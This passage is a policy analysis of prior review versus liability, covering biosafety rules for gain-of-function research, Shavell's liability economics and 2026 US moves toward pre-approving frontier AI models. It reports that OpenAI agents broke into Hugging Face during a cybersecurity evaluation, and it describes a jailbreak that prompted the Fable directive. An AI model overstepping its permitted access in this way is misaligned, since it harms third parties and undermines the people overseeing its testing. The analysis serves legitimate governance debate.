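Some critics of the new policy want strict rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told reporters that the policy could turn out to be either too loose or too strict, according to the Huxiu report. The problem is largely in the definitions. The government replaced a fixed list of pathogens with a general standard, and "significant negative societal consequences" can include a surge in hospital admissions or a fall in farm exports. Virologists also routinely do work that sounds alarming, such as changing which hosts a virus can infect so that it grows in mice or eggs. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether a particular case is dangerous.

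A list would be clearer, but it would cover only the organisms that people thought to include, and a scientist can make a dangerous microbe out of one that isn't on it. Some vagueness may be unavoidable in a rule about things that do not yet exist, which is a reason to publish decisions quickly so that scientists can see how the rule is applied. The policy requires the review body to report on its recommendations once a year.

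Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, went further than Lipsitch, saying the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safe facilities and training instead of "prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The government answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but adds only, in a footnote, that reviewers should weigh such benefits against the possible harm. This gives little assurance to a vaccine researcher who faces a five-year ban for a wrong answer.

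The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for this complaint. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Agencies also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Nobody has shown that the suspensions prevented a vaccine, and it would be very hard to show because the loss, as with the deaths attributed to IRBs, consists of discoveries that nobody made.

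The third worry is that the research will move elsewhere. A ban on American funding can affect research abroad, since NIH helped pay for the Rotterdam experiment, but not research that a foreign government funds itself. Within the United States, the strictest requirements apply to universities with federal grants, which already have biosafety committees and public minutes. A private laboratory with no such committee or public minutes could take over the work that universities abandon, and the public might then face a greater risk than before and know less about it. Segal thought the policy was at least a step toward holding other countries to American standards.

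It is unclear how often research moves for this reason. Cambridge is a mildly encouraging example, because the city halted recombinant DNA work in 1976 and later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Companies came mostly for the universities, but strict local rules evidently did not keep them away. But those rules allowed most of the work and scientists knew what they were, neither of which is true so far of the 2026 policy.

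### How far the licensing argument reaches

Hardly anyone seems to have called biosafety committees unconstitutional. Hamburger does not discuss them, and Kraemer and Gostin, who worry a good deal about the First Amendment, recommend them as a model. The closest arguments concern other laws. McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, reports that the American Bar Association and some legal scholars thought bans on cloning human embryos for research violated the First Amendment. He also mentions laws that require government approval before certain biological experiments. His own theory, however, gives a typical experiment no direct protection.

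Biosafety review is licensing, but Hamburger's absolute bar covers only words, and the NIH Guidelines apply when someone puts modified DNA into a cell, a virus or an organism. Scientists need approval whether or not they plan to publish. The committee does not edit questions or write warnings for people to sign. Covering privately funded work was one of the weakest points of the old human-subjects rules, but it causes less difficulty here because there is probably no constitutional right to grow a dangerous virus without a permit.

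Federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins easily meet Hamburger's objection to permits that only researchers need, because the rules cover possession, use and transfer, not just research. The 2026 policy is more open to the objection because it applies only to "life sciences research", but a claim that it singles out scientists would probably fail. Hardly anyone else tries to make a virus more contagious, and the government may choose which research to fund.

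The policy is more vulnerable to the charge of censorship where it deals with information. Its definition of harmful consequences includes "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, and scientists must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they classify their own work. If officials refused to fund a perfectly contained experiment only because of what readers might learn from it, the refusal would count as aimed at knowledge under both McDonald's test and Ram's. The government would reply that it need not pay for knowledge it considers dangerous. That argument is strong for grants, but it would not help if Congress extended the same rule to private laboratories.

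The policy is fairly restrained about publication itself. Journals "should consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly, but they do not have to. Scientists have less freedom, because their grants are conditional on a safety plan that can include warning a journal before they submit a paper, and other "information sharing management". If an agency used that phrase to require its approval of a manuscript, it would be imposing the kind of condition that the court struck down in Stanford's case.

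The policy also exempts purely computational work, unless it involves foreign countries or institutions on a government list. A scientist may use software to design a new virus, but federal funding rules apply once a proposal includes making it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology rather than ban such work. This exemption focuses the rule on physical danger rather than speech, which makes it easier to defend in court. It also means that a complete design for a dangerous virus could circulate before anyone had to ask permission.

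## Permission beforehand or liability afterwards

Critics of prior review, including Hamburger, mostly accept that researchers should answer for the harm they cause, but object to requiring them to get permission first. Press law reflects the same idea. Bhagwat quotes an 1825 Massachusetts ruling that the press was to be free, but that anyone who used it was to be "responsible in case of its abuse". The court compared this freedom to the right to keep firearms, which does not protect someone who uses them for destruction.

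Holding people liable afterwards works well if the prospect of paying makes them careful beforehand. That prospect would make people more careful in some kinds of research but have almost no effect in others.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation controls a danger better:

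- *Knowledge of the risk.* Liability leaves precautions to the people who run the activity. That is an advantage if they understand its dangers better than a regulator does.
- *Ability to pay.* People who could not pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.
- *The chance of a lawsuit.* Victims may never sue, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace or because each of them suffers only a little of it.
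- *Administrative cost.* A regulator has to check people's conduct whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under negligence law, as Shavell (2012) points out, a court looks only at cases where harm has occurred, so it can afford to look more closely. If 1,000 studies injure three people, courts examine at most three studies and review boards examine 1,000.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, and it leaves decisions about safety to the people carrying out an activity, who usually know its risks better than a regulator does. Regulation works better when those people could not pay for the harm they might cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. Shavell concluded that courts should deal with ordinary accidents and that regulators should directly control serious hazards to health and the environment.

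He put the comparison into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose someone spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident would do harm *h*. For society as a whole, the best level of care is the one that minimizes

x + p(x) × h

But a person with assets *y*, whose victims will sue with probability *q*, minimizes

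x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

The two match only if a lawsuit is certain and the person can pay for all the harm. Regulation has a different defect in the model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each person's activity is, so it has to set one standard for everyone. As a result, the safest people take too much care and the most dangerous too little. Regulation still does better than liability if *q* or *y* is low enough, or if the people it covers pose similar enough risks.

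### A developer that could not pay

If an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and its new model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But courts cannot take more than the developer has, so its expected liability is at most 0.1 percent of $10 billion, or $10 million.

Liability therefore gives the developer a thousandth of the incentive it should have to take care. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to the public and $5 million to the developer. If it cost $6 million, a developer that cared only about liability would skip it. A richer company would have a stronger incentive, but even one with $1 trillion would bear only a tenth of the expected harm.

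*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, such as an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Liability gives such parties too little incentive to take care. Shavell found that this problem is milder under negligence law than under strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under negligence law, taking proper care removes the whole liability.

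This makes little difference to the AI developer. Suppose proper care would reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. That care would reduce the developer's expected liability by $9 million under strict liability and $10 million under negligence law, while the public would gain $9 billion.

Developers have other reasons to be careful. Most people don't want to cause a disaster, and a company that caused one would lose its future profits. Shavell adds that the threat of prison can influence people who have too little money for a lawsuit to matter. But a company that goes bankrupt loses about as much after a $20 billion disaster as after a $10 trillion one, so the fear of bankruptcy does not grow with the harm.

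*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* favors liability for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules for every remote danger is expensive, but regulation where companies are too poor to pay damages. The AI example meets both conditions. But its expected harm is $10 billion, so the cost of writing rules is a weak reason to go without them.

The figure of 0.1 percent is the weakest part of the example, because there is no record of such disasters from which to calculate it. A developer that believed the risk was zero would see no reason to take care under any system of liability. Shavell extended his model to dangers that a regulator knows about but the parties underestimate, and liability does even worse there. But with a new technology, the regulator may know no more than the developer.

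### An interview study

At the other extreme, a sociologist plans to interview 100 adults about their work. Suppose two will become upset enough that $500 each would be fair compensation, so the expected harm is $1,000. If the sociologist spends 20 hours on the application, at $50 an hour, and the board's work costs another $500, review costs $1,500, which is more than it would save even if it prevented all the distress.

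The university could easily pay $1,000, but it probably would never have to. Hardly anyone would go to court over $500, and a judge might well decide that an upsetting question isn't grounds for a lawsuit. Liability would therefore do little to protect these people. The harm is so small that doing nothing may still be the best policy.

The result changes if disclosing the answers could harm the people interviewed. Suppose the interviews are about illegal drugs, and there is a 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost each of the 100 people $50,000. The expected harm is $50,000, so a board that reduced the chance of a leak by a tenth would save $5,000 on average. A rule requiring secure storage of recordings might reduce the risk as much without anyone reading the questions.

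### When review is worth its cost

Prior review does better than liability alone when

reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of reviewing + cost of delay + value of the good projects lost

The harm that prior review prevents has to be measured against what researchers would do if they were instead liable afterwards, since few would be wholly reckless. The good projects lost to review include those that reviewers wrongly refuse, those they spoil by requiring changes, and those that nobody proposes because approval seems unlikely.

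Even when the danger is large, delay can make review do more harm than good. If review cut the AI developer's risk by a tenth, it would be worth $1 billion. But if the model would bring the public $20 billion in benefits a year, a one-month delay would cost about $1.7 billion. A review that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion, enough to justify a delay of about three months. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how well the reviewers do their job, and nobody has managed to measure that for human-subjects research after half a century of IRBs.

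Prior review also has to do better than other kinds of regulation. In Shavell's model, regulation means a required level of care, and the state can require care without making anyone ask permission. It can set a safety standard, send inspectors and fine violators before anyone is hurt, just as it punishes drunk drivers who haven't crashed.

Fines of this kind avoid much of the problem of defendants who cannot pay, because a fine need not be as large as the possible harm. Suppose inspectors catch half the developers that omit a required precaution, and each developer caught pays a $1 billion fine. The expected penalty is $500 million, 50 times the expected liability in the example, and the developer can afford the fine. A critic who accepts punishment after the act can therefore support strong measures against dangerous research without supporting licensing.

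Legislators must know what precautions to require before they can write them into law. With a new kind of experiment, the necessary precautions may not be clear until someone has read the plan, and an inspector who arrives after a virus has escaped is too late. The case for prior review is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and the right precautions depend on the details of the project.

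Review can be used alongside liability. Shavell found that combining regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because fear of lawsuits will make the more dangerous parties do more than the minimum. Liability adds nothing if all the parties are too poor for it to affect them, and the AI developer is close to that position.

### The dangers of a censor

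These calculations assume that reviewers try to weigh a work's danger against its value. Thomas Emerson, a law professor at Yale, gave reasons to doubt that censors do in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). He compared a censor with a prosecutor who goes after a published book. The prosecutor has to commit time, money and staff, and then convince a jury, while the censor can suppress the book "by a simple stroke of the pen". Prosecutors deal with the few publications that attract their attention, but a censor examines all of them, including the harmless ones.

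Censors also tend to work out of public view, and their careers depend on finding things to suppress, a worry the Supreme Court later shared in *Freedman*. If a censor bans a book, the public can't read it to judge whether the ban was a mistake.

Vincent Blasi, another First Amendment scholar, argued in 1981 that decisions made before publication are too abstract, because an official has to guess how readers will react and may imagine the worst. Blasi also objected to the assumption behind licensing that speaking to the public is hazardous and needs special supervision.

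Much of this applies to experiments as well as books. A review board examines every study the rules cover, and it loses little by refusing or delaying a harmless one. The hidden loss may even be greater with experiments, because the manuscript of a banned book still exists and someone may print it later, but if a board stops an experiment, nobody learns what the result would have been.

Some of Emerson's objections to licensing speech apply much less to dangerous experiments. He thought licensing was dangerous partly because it is easy to enforce, since the state need only prove that the publisher had no license. Easy enforcement is an advantage when the experiment involves a virus that could start a pandemic. He also responded to the argument that a license gives publishers certainty about what is lawful, saying that society benefits from bolder people who will speak and risk punishment.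 That response suits publishers, whose risk is mostly personal, better than virologists, who may be risking the lives of strangers.

Blasi's point about abstract decisions applies in part to research on viruses. Engineers can test a laboratory's containment before the work begins, but nobody can be sure what a new virus will do until someone has made it. His objection to treating speech as hazardous has little force against a rule about such work, because making a virus more contagious is hazardous.

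Emerson accepted that severe penalties after the fact, ruthlessly enforced, could suppress more speech than licensing does. The same could be true of research. A sociologist who risked losing her house over a badly judged question might prefer a board that approved her questions within a week.

### Risk without consent

Adding up costs and benefits may leave out a moral objection. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbor and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbor never finds out. The man has done no damage that a court could make him pay for, yet most people would say he wronged the neighbor. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that exposes a city to a grave risk without its consent wrongs the people there even if nothing escapes, but liability for harm would apply only if someone were harmed.

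One objection to the argument is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. A commuter may hit a pedestrian, and an airliner may crash into a house, so nobody could drive or fly if everyone at risk had a veto. Defenders usually reply that the argument covers only grave risks, and that ordinary risks are fair because people impose them on each other and share the benefits. Most people endangered by drivers, for example, also use the roads. The neighbors of a virus laboratory impose no comparable risk on the scientists, though they might benefit from a vaccine.

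It is hard to say which risks are grave. The laboratory discussed earlier had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill a million people. In a world of eight billion, the average person's chance of dying from such a pandemic is about one in 80 million a year, smaller than many risks that people accept from strangers without complaint. If the wrong depends on the danger to each person, this laboratory hardly wrongs anyone. Its work is alarming because of the total number of expected deaths, which is again a matter of costs and benefits.

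The consent argument is much stronger for dangers that would affect nearly everyone. If an activity has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everybody, each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being killed by it, and few people would knowingly let a neighbor impose that risk on them.

Even then, prior review does not supply the missing consent, because a committee of experts cannot agree to a risk on behalf of people who never chose the committee. An elected council like the one in Cambridge has a better claim to speak for its residents, but an escaped organism could spread well beyond those residents. The argument is also no reason to prefer licensing to a law that forbids grave risks and punishes anyone who takes them.

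### Insurance, bonds and registration

Several other schemes act before harm occurs without giving an official the power to refuse.

*Compulsory insurance* makes people pay for risks they could not otherwise cover. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes this person buy $500,000 of coverage, the premium will be about $5,000. If the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, it will also charge careful customers less. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save $500 in premiums, while someone without insurance would save only $100 in expected liability.

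Liability insurance can make people more careless if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Shavell noted in 1986 that the Soviet Union banned it, apparently for this reason.

Insurance would help less with the AI developer. Full coverage would cost at least $10 billion, which is everything the developer owns, and no insurer could pay a claim of $10 trillion. A $100 billion policy might be possible, at a premium of about $100 million. That is ten times the developer's expected liability but only a hundredth of the expected harm. Insurers would also have to set premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

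If researchers must have insurance before they begin, an insurer can stop a project by refusing coverage, just as a review board can by refusing approval. The applicant can try another insurer, whereas a scientist turned down by a university's board usually can't go to another board. But if every insurer refuses, private companies have in effect denied permission, and they may not have to give the applicant a reason.

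The state could instead require minimum assets. This would keep out people who could never pay, but it would also exclude many who ought to go ahead. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars in losses, although the expected loss is only about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million would exclude firms that were willing and able to pay the expected loss. In research, such a rule would favor wealthy institutions over independent scholars, regardless of how careful either was.

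Under a *bond*, the researcher deposits money before starting and forfeits it after causing harm or breaking a safety rule. This keeps the researcher from spending or hiding the money before a court can collect it. But nobody can post a bond for more than they can raise, so when research could cause a catastrophe, a bond is more useful for guaranteeing fines than for compensating victims. Bonds also have a bad history in the regulation of speech. Emerson notes that England's Licensing Act of 1662 required master printers to post them.

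*Registration without approval* is the mildest of these schemes. The researcher tells an agency what the project involves and may then begin. Scientists already notify their biosafety committees in this way for some genetic experiments. The agency can inspect the work, or go to court if it sees a serious danger, but it has to justify interfering. Victims can also find out more easily whom to sue. Emerson counted compulsory registration before speaking as a form of prior restraint, but thought the objections to licensing often apply to it less strongly.

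Even registration may be more trouble than it is worth for most interviews. For dangerous experiments, registration helps only if someone reads the notice and acts in time. An agency could have 30 days to object before the work begins, which would be enough for many projects. But if the agency could extend that period until it was satisfied, this would be almost the same as requiring a license.

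## Proposals and practice in pre-approving frontier AI

In June 2026 the US government forced one company's new AI models off the market and got another to hold back its next one. These were frontier models, at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Ten days before the first of these events, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Scholars and senators had already proposed statutory permission systems, which differ considerably in what they would require permission for.

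### What would need permission

A company that builds a frontier model passes several points at which a law could make it stop and ask.

*Starting a training run.* A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Before it starts, a reviewer can look at the plan, the computing budget and tests of smaller models, but nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Refusing permission prevents any danger from the model, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the model would have been dangerous.

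A developer's staff may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. They may also let it carry out long tasks as an agent, with little supervision. A reviewer could test the actual model at this stage.

When a developer releases a model through a service, customers send requests to the developer's computers, often through a programming interface (API), and the weights stay on those computers. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model, so a mistaken approval is partly reversible.

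Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. Nobody can recall the copies, so mistakes are harder to correct here than in any other release decision.

These gates can be combined. An analysis in Lawfare describes a single license that a developer would need before starting and have to keep through training and deployment, as well as separate licenses for hardware owners, developers and the companies that deploy models. A third version would require a license only for deployment but let the regulator refuse it because of how the developer had trained the model. Developers could then start training without a license, but they might spend a lot of money on a model they cannot deploy.

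### From the 2023 ideas to the current proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for an independent licensing body. Congress enacted neither proposal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations but not to wait for approval. Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

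In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) give the fullest legal analysis of a permission system, which they call approval regulation. They consider requiring approval for training, for API access and for the release of weights. The developer would have to show that a model was safe, and start making that case before development began. Mark and Scher present this as an example of a legally robust policy, but say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing it. They draw on three existing regulators.

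The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and parts, and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The first approval carries over to AI fairly well, but manufacturing approval matters less because every copy of a model's weights is identical and costs almost nothing to make.

The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory studies through human trials and agency review, and keeps monitoring it after it goes on sale. Mark and Scher think a similar series of stages for AI would leave fewer surprises after approval. But a drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers to a substance that cannot act on its own, while an AI agent may act on its own during testing and affect people outside the test.

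The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a license to operate it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, Mark and Scher suggest keeping systems off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the weights out. This is the most useful of the three comparisons for internal use of AI, because a reactor's owner needs the operating license before switching it on, even if no one is buying the electricity.

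Congress would have to create the agency or give an existing one new powers. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for a technology that changes this fast. They also want the law to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because a company refused permission can challenge the procedure as unfair only if it has lost something the law already gave it. Stoddard's argument on behalf of researchers turned down by review boards faces the same obstacle.

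Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so it is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing. The department would use the results to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing.

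Any of these gates would be pointless if a developer could secretly bypass it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Such checks matter most for training and internal use, which happen out of sight, since a regulator can hardly miss a public release.

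### Why a compute threshold can miss

A regulator who wants to control training has to decide which runs matter before the models exist. Computing power is the obvious measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 operations, which is right at the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

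Computing power is also easier to police than most other ingredients of AI. An article in Just Security points out that a handful of firms make the specialized chips and a small number of cloud providers offer access to them. It suggests that governments could license training runs above a threshold and require a risk assessment for access to the largest computing clusters.

The difficulty with a computing threshold is that the same capability tends to require less computing over time. If better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in one year could be matched with 10^26 the next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, well below the threshold.

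Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's new models that year, unless the government had revised the definition in time. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing used to train these models had typically been too high. Outsiders could not have told which models were below the threshold, and a regulator would have had to rely on the developer's own records or an audit of them.

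Lowering the compute threshold would cover more frontier models, but also many that are well behind the frontier. The alternative is to measure capability directly, which a developer can do only once there is a model to test. A law could use a low compute threshold to decide who must report a training run, and capability tests to decide who needs permission for later steps. Regulators would still have to guess, before a run, how capable the resulting model would be.

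Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, would avoid the problem by regulating companies instead of their models. A rule about how a large developer manages risk applies whatever the size of its latest training run. It could miss a small company that cheaply built something dangerous, though few small companies are now near the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that regulating how people use AI, the other common alternative, can be at least as burdensome as regulating models.

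### Why a gate at release can come too late

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and reported on it in August.

A rule that required permission only for release would not have covered what the agents did, because OpenAI was testing them and not offering them to customers. Requiring approval before release can also create risk, because the regulator will want thorough tests of a model's most dangerous abilities, and those tests can cause harm if the developer does not contain them properly.

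Biosafety committees deal with a similar problem by approving the containment before the experiment. An AI regulator could do the same, for instance by setting requirements for the computers on which developers test agents. Requiring approval for every internal use would be much harder, since a developer's staff constantly try out new versions of a model. A developer whose facility had passed inspection could run many tests there without asking again, much as researchers can in a laboratory with the right level of containment.

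Internal use also matters because developers use AI to build the next generation of AI. In a blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development and says that effective governance needs visibility into how capabilities are changing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research and how much humans oversee it, and report major changes within four business days. Developers would have to register this information but would not need approval to proceed. Whether four business days is soon enough depends on how fast the research is moving.

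### Executive Order 14409

The administration considered something stricter in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected.

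The order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies.
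3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

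Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only keeps officials from using that section as their authority. Another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an agency for ignoring the disclaimer.

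The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in the voluntary design. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about models and security flaws in one place, making its own systems a more attractive target.

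### Anthropic's Fable 5

On June 12, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

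Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had issued the order under its national security export powers. These powers could reach customers inside the United States because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic did not name the statute. The department's main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a developer challenging such an order would probably have to rely on the Constitution.

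The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the decision to an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the directive gave no details and officials had described the problem only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which other public models could do without a jailbreak. In the law firm Steptoe's slightly more worrying account, the model also showed, in one case, how to exploit a flaw.

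Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow example were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. This is the company's own account, and it had a great deal to lose in the dispute, but nobody in the government has published a standard that addresses that objection. Administration officials blamed the company, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a former official who said the president will force changes on a company that is slow to deal with problems.

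The government relented in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5*. On June 30 the Commerce Department dropped its export controls on Fable 5, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes as a license requirement. Fable returned the next day.

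By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. Steptoe reports that the company also agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The last commitment goes well beyond repairing a jailbreak, because it gives officials a say in models that do not exist yet.

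### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology.

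On June 26 OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI executives told WIRED that the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, and that they could not explain how the White House made its decisions (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

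Nobody has cited a law that required any of this. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026). It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems and others.

OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, ending the limits 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported the day before that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but this account of what happened is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo.

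### A framework nobody has published

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, so neither the Fable directive nor the GPT-5.6 request followed its procedures. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public did not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments.

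The table compares government practice with the two American proposals that describe a pre-approval process in some detail. "Appeal" means a way to challenge a refusal.

| Scheme | Gate | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation, as Mark and Scher analyze it | Training, API access and release of weights | An agency with new powers from Congress | The developer shows that the model is safe | Depends partly on what the law entitles a developer to |
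| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Deployment | Department of Energy | Taking part in testing, with no pass mark | No special procedure |
| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | The NSA director decides which models count | Classified cyber test for coverage, nothing public on release | No enforceable rights |
| Fable directive | Access after release | Commerce Department | Unpublished | Limited review in court |
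| GPT-5.6 request | Wider release | Two White House offices | Unpublished | None, since it was officially a request |

### Is it licensing?

The Fable directive had the force of law, as licensing does, but it came after the model was on sale, so it was closer to a product recall than to pre-approval. The GPT-5.6 request came before release but was not legally binding. Critics who call the result de facto licensing are in effect combining the two events, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight may not feel free to refuse a request.

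The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument at length. It warns of hypothetical abuses, in which a president could secretly favor one company or give one political party the newest models before an election. The center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was.

Ball reached much the same view from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get the license. He also gave the administration some credit, saying its actions showed that the United States now took catastrophic AI risk seriously. Ball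 has since joined OpenAI, a company with a stake in the outcome, and announced the move in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Two legal objections concern the government's discretion. Four days before the Fable directive, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. In October, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts protected expression at risk.

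Defenders reply that the order covers very little. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said it should apply only to models with a real leap in hacking ability, not routine updates, and that a 30-day window lets companies take part without delaying a release (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). The White House science office agreed that overseeing every new model would chill speech and innovation. Events have partly supported them. The two interruptions lasted 18 and 13 days, short by the standards of a review board, and both models reached the public. However, Fable's customers had no warning, and OpenAI delayed its broad release.

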